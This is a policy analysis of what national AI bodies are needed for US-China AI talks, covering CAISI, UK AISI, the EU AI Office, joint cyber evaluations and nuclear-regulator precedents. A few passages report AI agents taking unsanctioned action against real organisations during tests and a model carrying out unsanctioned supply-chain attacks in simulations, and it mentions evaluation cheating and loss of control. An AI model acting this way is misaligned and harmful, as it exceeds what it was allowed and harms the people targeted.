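# Designing a national AI security body that can negotiate with foreign governments

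## What a counterpart body does and how the question arose

A counterpart body is a national institution that a foreign government can deal with on AI safety. It understands the technology well enough to discuss it, has the authority to speak for its state, and lasts long enough to keep an agreement after the officials who made it have left. Many countries have such institutions for civil aviation or nuclear power, but neither the United States nor China had one for advanced AI when they opened an official dialogue on AI in 2026. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 briefing from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, reviews the agencies on both sides and finds the necessary skills and powers spread among more than a dozen of them.

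The risks come from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models and revise them quickly. A single model may help with hacking, biology and military planning, subjects that governments usually give to separate ministries. There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the United States and China would hold their first AI talks under President Trump in September. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the delegations to settle little beyond basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

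Governments find out what a model can do through evaluations, which are structured tests of its abilities and tendencies. An evaluator might give a model real software and see whether it finds the flaws and writes a working attack, or ask biologists to judge whether its answers would help someone make a pathogen. A score means little to anyone who does not know how the tester ran the model, so two governments that want to compare results each need people who run evaluations themselves.

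Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1, and unofficial talks between experts and former officials Track 2. Experts have gone further than officials on AI. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series that began in 2023, Chinese scientists including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao signed statements with Western colleagues on red lines that AI should not cross. None of these scientists can commit a government. A counterpart body is useful mainly in Track 1, where talks need someone who can.

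### The five functions

Asia Society divides the work into five functions: technical evaluation, national-security review, judgement of industrial consequences, diplomatic coordination and political authorization. To see what each involves, suppose one government proposes that each side warn the other before a company releases a model able to break into electricity networks.

Technical evaluation comes first, because someone has to establish which models have that ability and how reliably they show it. Security officials then have to work out what the warning would reveal about the state's own cyber operations, and whether the other side's warnings would justify that disclosure. The government also needs to assess the industrial consequences, because the company that built the model may lose months of sales, possibly to foreign competitors. Diplomatic coordination means getting the agencies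 to agree on one position, taking it to the other side and bringing back the reply. Finally, someone with the authority to bind the government has to approve the bargain.

In Washington, a different office answers each of these questions. The Commerce Department houses the main testing centre. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence and cyber agencies assess threats. Commerce also runs export controls and industrial policy, the State Department has an arms-control bureau, and the Treasury leads the trade negotiations that led to the AI dialogue. Only the president and his closest advisers can authorize a deal. According to the briefing, no American or Chinese agency combines all five functions.

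Its remedy is looser than a single super-agency. Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to emerge over at least one to two years. Expert bodies would exchange evaluation methods under the supervision of security and diplomatic institutions, starting with risks that both governments already acknowledge, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. A counterpart body in this sense could be one agency or a small office that can call on several. The foreign delegation needs to know whether the people across the table can get an answer to each of the five questions, and whether their government will stand by it.

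### The expertise-authority gap

The briefing's central idea, which it calls the expertise-authority gap, is that the agencies that can evaluate models are not the ones with power.

The American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which sits inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let it examine advanced models, but CAISI does not license models and cannot hold back a release. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluation reports while the government implemented a new executive order.

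The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, has the opposite problem. It played a major part in drafting that order and sought to lead on frontier models. But it works on network defence, ransomware and state-backed hacking, so a model that helps someone design a pathogen falls outside its work. A Chinese delegation would have to see CAISI to compare testing methods and go to another body to get a promise.

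China's Cyberspace Administration (CAC) requires generative AI services to clear its filing and registration system, and it requires security assessments from the developers of the large models underneath them. No American agency has this power. But the CAC specializes in online information, data and algorithms rather than frontier risk. Much of the relevant expertise is in research institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has no formal authority to negotiate. In July 2025 the laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, a group that links Chinese and Western safety researchers.

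Some American agencies have partly closed the gap. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (the Energy Department's nuclear-weapons agency) and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see how they might help nuclear or radiological proliferation. This work combines knowledge and security standing, but only on one subject. The executive order of 2 June 2026 aims at something similar for cyber risks. It has national-security agencies work with CAISI on a classified benchmark for deciding which models are "covered", and encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, though companies may decline. Keeping the benchmark secret is a sensible precaution at home, but it will make a common definition with Beijing harder to reach, since American negotiators could not disclose their own threshold.

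### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

Fudan University traces the talks to the San Francisco summit of November 2023, where Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Each side published its own account. The meeting produced no joint statement, shared project or set of rules, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* in the newsletter Geopolitechs. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese about American restrictions on chips.

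When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they added one sentence of substance, which affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's published account. The sentence names no agency to carry it out and hardly needed to, because each president was speaking about his own chain of command. Promises about frontier models are harder to make because companies own the models, and a government has to learn what the models can do before it can promise anything about them.

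The Geneva channel lapsed after the change of administration in Washington. According to Geopolitechs, the Trump administration at first showed little interest in reviving it, and the two countries' dealings on AI centred on chips and computing power.

Trump then visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI. The announcement, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave neither a date nor a responsible agency. Washington issued no matching statement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from getting hold of AI models. Trump told Fox News that guardrails had come up, but that they were hard to impose while the two countries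 were competing.

The next step came during the trade negotiations, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for economic talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* counts the September talks as the first round of the new dialogue, with He and Bessent as chairs.

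On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House published the most specific text so far, a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

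Bessent explained part of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the countries. Exchanging testing practices is a job for evaluators, and the Treasury has not traditionally been a major player on AI. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

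Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ on how much the two sides agreed. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Global Times (2026) relayed. In the Chinese readout, both sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The American claim came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this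 agreement. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Trump went further than Bessent, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no content, timetable or method. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief item from the day of the meeting, makes the stronger claim that the presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails". That phrase is best treated as unconfirmed, because it does not appear in Global Times' version of the Xinhua account or in the reported words of Trump and Bessent. The same item also reports that the two sides agreed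 to maintain their trade truce, which Beijing's readout did not mention, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

UDN reported that the two governments had set the exchange promised by November for the 27th and were preparing it through their trade-talk channels. At the start of December, there was still no confirmation that the delegations had met that day. Trump and Xi were also due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami, which was still days away on 3 December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

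In two and a half years, the two governments had put into writing a sentence on nuclear weapons, an agreement to talk, and a channel without published rules. Individual officials led the talks, but neither government had publicly assigned an agency to run them.

### Missing institutions or mistrust

Observers disagree about why so little has come of the talks. An Asia Society briefing blames missing institutions. It argues that when leaders endorse talks but no agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through, the talks produce a channel that never becomes a process. The briefing does not deny that mistrust is fundamental, but it argues that even when both leaders want something, they have nobody to turn it into working arrangements. The events of the autumn fit this explanation well, since two presidents approved an incident channel and weeks later the public still did not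 know who would answer it.

The briefing's main historical evidence is weaker. The briefing argues that the Geneva channel failed primarily because generalist diplomats and security staff ran it, without institutions that had technical capacity or authority over frontier models. But Brookings describes the American team in Geneva as technical experts who faced political and foreign-policy officials. If that is right, the American team's expertise was no help without matching expertise on the other side. This supports the case for counterpart bodies but gives a different reason for the channel's failure. A new president also took office eight months after Geneva, and he might have dropped the talks however well an agency had run them.

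The opposing view is that rivalry limits the talks and new agencies would not change that. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor after the Beijing summit that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The disagreement does not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported a dialogue, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to one. In China, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the Shenzhen summit would not alter the American choice to compete strategically. Three days before that summit, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on China's access to advanced chips. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while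 keeping its technological lead.

If these critics are right, the texts may be vague on purpose. A government that expects to compete has good reason to leave its obligations undefined, and better staff would not change that. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, said of the year's three summits that Beijing's goal was to keep talking and drag things out.

The two explanations are hardest to separate when it comes to model access. Chinese researchers argue that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system under test. Officials in Washington can easily interpret this as a demand for American technology, and Anthropic has refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model. Reorganising agencies would not remove that suspicion, but it might allow the two countries to cooperate despite it, if each tested its own models and the evaluators compared only their methods.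 Bessent's proposed exchange of best practices could take that form, though it would still require evaluators on both sides who have permission to talk to each other.

Named bodies do exist in other parts of the relationship, and they offer some evidence. American and Chinese defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November. A military working group on maritime safety then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, at the same time as the Shenzhen summit and the new chip rules. These standing groups kept meeting even though the two militaries' rivalry is at least as sharp as the rivalry over AI. Yet a memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, which The Korea Times attributes partly to differing views within the US administration.

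Trade looks much the same. The presidents' May summit led to a joint Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But the first accounts of the Shenzhen summit gave no starting date for the tariff cuts the board is supposed to deliver. Standing bodies seem able to keep a conversation going through a bad week, whereas the Geneva channel could not do so through a change of president. They do not produce agreement by themselves, and part of the obstacle to the memorandum was the difficulty one government had in getting its own agencies to agree.

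The incident channel could become a fairer test of the two explanations. The two countries could agree on a notification threshold, the level of harm at which one side must alert the other, without either giving up much of its lead. If both governments appoint competent people to write one and they still fail, mistrust would be the better explanation. So far, neither government has publicly said who would write it.

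## What AI safety institutes can and cannot do as negotiating partners

AI safety institutes employ the people best equipped to write a notification threshold. These government-backed technical bodies test frontier models and develop methods for testing them. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023, around the AI summit at Bletchley Park, and several other countries followed. Most of these institutes have no power to regulate, but they already sign agreements with each other and run joint tests, so they are the closest existing thing to counterpart bodies.

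### The British and American institutes

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI is established by its own statute. UK AISI is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, so ministers can reshape it without asking Parliament. CAISI is a level further down, inside an agency of the US Commerce Department. A House committee has backed a bill to establish CAISI in statute.

CAISI also has much less money than UK AISI. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October 2026. Even spread over four years, the increase alone would be at least three times CAISI's annual appropriation each year. Yet American companies build most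 of the models that both institutes need to test.

Both institutes depend on those companies' consent. UK AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. CAISI's arrangements with five leading developers are also voluntary. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed its online description of three of them, with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Foreign governments can no longer look there for the terms on which CAISI gets access to those companies' models.

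Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or repair a flaw, but persuasion has had some effect. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, UK AISI's close relations with developers have helped to fix vulnerabilities before AI systems were widely used. That cooperation depends on the companies' goodwill and, for UK AISI, on the US government's as well. Asia Society notes that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had used export rules to bar "foreign nationals" from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A similar order could cut British testers off from the next model.

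UK AISI publishes results on named American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, while CAISI's best-known reports concern Chinese models. UK AISI has also disclosed that during one of its routine cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It then changed the security of its testing environment. Any government or company that lends a model to a foreign tester takes on this kind of risk, and would want to know that the tester discloses such incidents.

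UK AISI also made agreements with the French research institute Inria and the American and Canadian institutes in 2024, and with the Australian institute in 2026. In June 2026, the British and German governments, rather than their institutes, issued a joint statement on AI safety. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes UK AISI as keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China, on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

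### The EU AI Office, Japan and Singapore

The EU AI Office has legal authority over the models it evaluates. The European Commission set it up in 2024 as part of its own staff, and it supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Office. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and restrict the model's sale in Europe or order its withdrawal. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties.

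The European Commission can offer a foreign government enforceable promises, which neither London nor Washington can. If it promises that companies selling models in Europe will submit to a certain test, it can make them do it. The AI Act also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, once the two sides have agreed how to protect it.

The Office is further from national-security decisions than the two institutes are. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Office also cannot conclude an international agreement, which requires a decision by the Council, made up of the member states' ministers. It could discuss with Beijing how to test a model for hacking ability, but it could not say what European intelligence services would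 do with a warning.

Japan and Singapore have smaller institutes without enforcement powers. Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, and several ministries help direct it. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Singapore has made good use of its ability to talk to both the United States and China. In April 2025 it hosted American, Chinese and other researchers at a conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of safety research priorities.

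### How two institutes test a model together

The agreement that the British and American institutes signed in April 2024 covers joint tests, shared research findings, shared access to models and staff exchanges. They first used it in late 2024 to jointly test two American models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They could do this only because the developers gave them access.

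UK AISI and CAISI's test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went differently. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before that deadline, so the testers presumably used a hosted service. The assessment mentions no agreement with Moonshot, but it does say that the "specifics" of K3's hosting limited the institutes to a selection of their cyber tests.

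The institutes got much better terms for the American models they used as a comparison. They tested versions, unavailable to the public, with the system-level safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The developers' cooperation therefore affected the comparison, because the American scores show something close to full ability, while K3 was tested unmodified. K3's safeguards did not, however, stop it from attempting attacks.

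The institutes then ran two tests. One was ExploitBench, a public set of standard tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to build the most powerful attack it can for each. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier.

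The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven out of ten for the two best models. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gives it access and tells it to attack.

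They disclosed the limits of their tests. The simulated network has no defenders, does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route that its designers deliberately included. K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the others. Each attempt stopped at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and UK AISI has separately found that raising such caps changes how capable a model appears.

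The published joint results fill one page, with scores, charts and a description of each test, but the page does not show which institute ran which part. It gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave it 21.4% on the same benchmark. The joint page does not explain the difference, which does not affect the ranking. But it would matter if two governments had agreed that a score of 23% triggers a warning. They would need a common rule on token limits, safeguards and software before either could say whether GLM-5.2 had reached the threshold, and institutes that already work together are the obvious choice to write that rule.

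### The international network

Larger groups run joint tests through what began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network held its founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. By February 2026 it had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

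The network works to make AI tests comparable between countries. In July 2025, UK AISI reported on a joint exercise on how to test AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on good practice in evaluation. The network does not issue binding rules or inspect anyone, and members face no penalty for ignoring its advice. But if evaluators in two countries have already agreed on how to run a test, their diplomats do not need to negotiate it.

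China took no part in the network's founding meeting and is still not a member. Its lack of a government institute may be part of the reason but cannot be all of it, because Australia joined a year before announcing its own institute. The members were the United States and countries on good terms with it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes the network as part of an American strategy to have safety practices adopted as widely as possible. RAND also argues that the lack of a Chinese institute need not prevent contact, since several Chinese organisations do similar work.

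A better reason for caution, which RAND points out, is that developers could use an evaluation of a model's hacking skills to train those skills into a model. A network that shares its test material freely with China would be giving it some of the means to do this. This is an argument for keeping certain tests out of a shared collection, but a weaker one against Chinese participation in discussions of token limits or error bars, which would give away little useful information.

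### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also began a programme with the Home Office on the criminal misuse of AI. Its research has remained broader than those security risks. Since the change, UK AISI has studied how chatbots persuade people and whether models would sabotage safety research, and a fund it runs with partners has supported 60 projects on making AI systems behave as intended.

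The American change in June 2025 came with a sharper political message. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new CAISI was to be industry's main contact in government for testing, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy. Axios's *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that, according to one source, an early draft of the press release left the institute's duties largely unchanged. Axios also noted that the institute had been left out of that year's AI summit in Paris.

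By November 2026 the centre had another official name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its present tasks, some of which would suit a counterpart body well. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, and develops testing methods with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. Other tasks would trouble a foreign delegation. The centre must assess "adversary" systems for backdoors and foreign influence, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad, and help secure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

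The best argument for renaming the institute is that it still exists. The Geneva dialogue did not survive the change of president, but the institute stayed in NIST and kept testing. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" as a sign of bipartisan support. A narrower focus may also help diplomacy, because Washington and Beijing both worry about cyberattacks and biological misuse and can discuss these risks without accepting each other's views on bias or free speech.

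However, the new tasks tie the evaluator to one side of a commercial contest. An official who must keep foreign rules off American products has a stake in finding that those products need no rules. Loss of control, where AI systems act outside human direction, also has no clear place in the list because of the emphasis on "demonstrable" risks. Xi has raised that danger publicly, and Chinese and Western scientists have already found common ground on it. CAISI studies how models misbehave and has published on cheating in evaluations, so its staff could discuss the subject, but it is less clear whether its mandate would let them negotiate on it.

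### The publication pause

The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources when it reported that CAISI was told in June 2026 to pause its public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the instruction as part of a White House fight over who reviews powerful models and how much the public sees. That month's executive order partly answers these questions by putting the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the classified benchmark. The NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

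Some secrecy is defensible. A detailed report on how a model breaks into software could help attackers, and a published threshold would reveal what worries American cyber agencies. Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, accepted the NSA's role in his letter of 30 June. He asked only that CAISI publish as much as possible, because outside researchers build on its findings and businesses get warnings about Chinese models from its reports.

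The pause was either short or partial. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. Neither announcement explained whether the administration had lifted the instruction or made an exception. Both reports were about Chinese models. If the administration lets CAISI publish unflattering findings about foreign models but withholds findings about American ones, readers abroad will discount all its findings, including the accurate ones.

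An instruction like this does further harm to negotiations. Suppose CAISI assured Beijing that a new American model could not break into power grids. Even if Chinese officials trusted the testers' skill, they could discount the assurance because they would not know whether the White House would have let CAISI report the opposite. They would learn nothing from CAISI's silence either, because it could mean that CAISI found no danger or that someone told it not to report its findings.

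An institute under tight political control does have one advantage as a partner. It probably speaks for the government, and negotiators need to know the government's position. Intelligence services exchange information without publishing any of it. But an incident channel has to carry facts about models, and credibility matters more there than discipline. A government could protect that credibility by fixing in advance which results it will share with the other side, so that no official decides case by case after seeing them.

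UK AISI gives Beijing a partial alternative to relying on Washington for information about American models. It kept publishing about them after June, and in September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But Beijing would still be relying on a close American ally whose access to the models depends on American companies.

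### What CAISI's tests of Chinese models do to its standing

CAISI has tested several leading Chinese models, as President Trump's AI Action Plan called for. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the Chinese models behind in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. That November it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

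The quality of the work is easiest to judge in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The evaluators downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers with its developer's recommended settings. To check that they had not handicapped it by mistake, they reproduced the developer's results on two benchmarks. For the mathematics tests, they used a special prompt from Z.ai, which a tester who wanted a bad result could have left out to lower the scores by 5 to 10%.

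CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 reported both strengths and weaknesses, which propaganda seldom does. CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and apparently harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. It also found that the model never refused in ten tasks that involved building software attacks, and that it answered more sensitive biological questions than American models did. CAISI judged its cyber abilities comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in its own study of open models. The two institutes are partners and not wholly independent, but their agreement is still some evidence that the estimates are sound.

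A Chinese official could be less happy with the same report. Z.ai claimed that its model's coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI placed it well below the older Opus 4.6, based on a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. Keeping the test private stops developers from training on the answers, but it also means that Z.ai cannot check the result. Politicians in the US also use CAISI's findings as a commercial argument. Budd, for example, praised its work on DeepSeek for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". Asia Society concludes that CAISI is indispensable to a serious discussion of evaluation but politically awkward as a formal diplomatic counterpart.

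Unequal access to models makes the relationship even more lopsided. Leading Chinese companies publish their weights, so CAISI can examine their models without asking permission, but Chinese evaluators cannot do this with closed American models. If the two sides exchanged testing methods, the Americans would already know a good deal about Chinese systems, while the Chinese would have to accept American descriptions of the closed models. Beijing may reasonably ask for something in return, such as American models' results on tests both sides have agreed on.

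None of this disqualifies CAISI's staff from the talks. Arms-control experts also study the weapons of the country they negotiate with, and ignoring those weapons would not earn them more trust. But CAISI would find it hard to present itself as a neutral partner on method while it also publishes the comparisons and promotes American standards. A government could separate these jobs, with one team writing public reports on foreign products and another, under its own rules, handling technical exchange.

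### Which of the five functions an institute fills

Technical evaluation is what institutes do well, and no other civilian body in Britain or the United States does it across as many subjects. Even in evaluation, CAISI's remit is limited to unclassified work, so its experts may not know the threshold their own government applies.

AI safety institutes contribute to national-security review but do not control it. UK AISI shares its cyber work with the National Cyber Security Centre, and CAISI works with the intelligence agencies on methods. Britain's October 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The government did not simply add this task to UK AISI's work.

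An institute learns early what a rule would cost developers because its staff talk to them constantly. But it is poorly placed to weigh that cost, since it would lose its access if it antagonized them. The EU AI Office depends less on developers' goodwill, so it can be firmer with them.

AI safety institutes can do little diplomatic coordination. They can reach agreements with each other, but they cannot make a foreign ministry and an intelligence service agree on one position. CAISI has barely begun even expert-level contact with China, and Asia Society found that American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers. RAND suggests starting with subjects that give away little technology, such as risk-management rules, red lines, incident reporting and how to run an institute, so that the experts know each other before a crisis.

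No institute can give political authorization. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a notification threshold, CAISI could design the test and tell when a model had crossed the threshold, but another body would have to make the company allow the test, and a third would decide whether to send the warning.

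## How nuclear regulators and treaty authorities deal with foreign governments

Governments have spent more than fifty years working out how technical experts, diplomats and political leaders should share responsibility for nuclear diplomacy. In the United States, one agency licenses reactors, another negotiates with foreign governments, and a statute sets out when each must consult the other. International agreements on nuclear material and chemical weapons require each member to maintain a national office or system that foreign inspectors can work with.

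### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics argued that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak, according to a history published by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). By 1974, supporters of nuclear power agreed with its critics that separate agencies should promote and regulate it.

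President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened the following January, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), the official historians of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Department. The NRC took over licensing and safety, while weapons and energy development went to a research administration that became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Congress put five commissioners in charge of the NRC, with fixed five-year terms and no more than three from any one party. These rules don't fully protect the commissioners. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson years before his term was due to end.

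CAISI has a milder version of the AEC's conflict of interest, since it tests models for dangers while also promoting American standards and resisting foreign regulation. The AEC could order a company to fix a reactor, but CAISI has no comparable power over AI developers.

Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without an NRC licence. Applicants must submit the design and a safety analysis, and the NRC can refuse a licence, attach conditions or shut down an operating plant. It shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. Resident inspectors, usually at least two per site, work at the plants full time. Company officers who learn of a violation or a serious defect must tell the NRC, and those who knowingly fail to do so face a civil penalty, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Energy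 Reorganization Act of 1974*. Fees from licence holders and applicants cover most of the NRC's budget. Congress pays for some work that should not be billed to any particular company, including much of the NRC's international work.

These powers also make the NRC useful to foreign regulators. When one asks how a type of valve has performed in American plants, the NRC can answer from its inspection records and the reports companies had to file. CAISI can describe only the models that developers have chosen to show it or that anyone can download.

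### What the NRC does abroad

Much of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) foreign work is routine. It has arrangements with regulators in more than forty countries to exchange safety information, and some include staff exchanges. The arrangements typically run five years and cover technical matters, so the regulators can renew them without a new treaty. The NRC has cooperated with China on nuclear safety since the early 1980s. In the 2010s, American and Chinese regulators were both overseeing construction of the same Westinghouse reactor design, the AP1000, so each had a practical reason to learn what the other's inspectors found.

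The NRC also licenses exports of reactors and nuclear fuel. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a guide for members of Congress, lists the conditions. The buyer must accept safeguards, which are International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts the material to weapons. The buyer must also physically protect the material and get American consent before reprocessing it or passing it to a third country.

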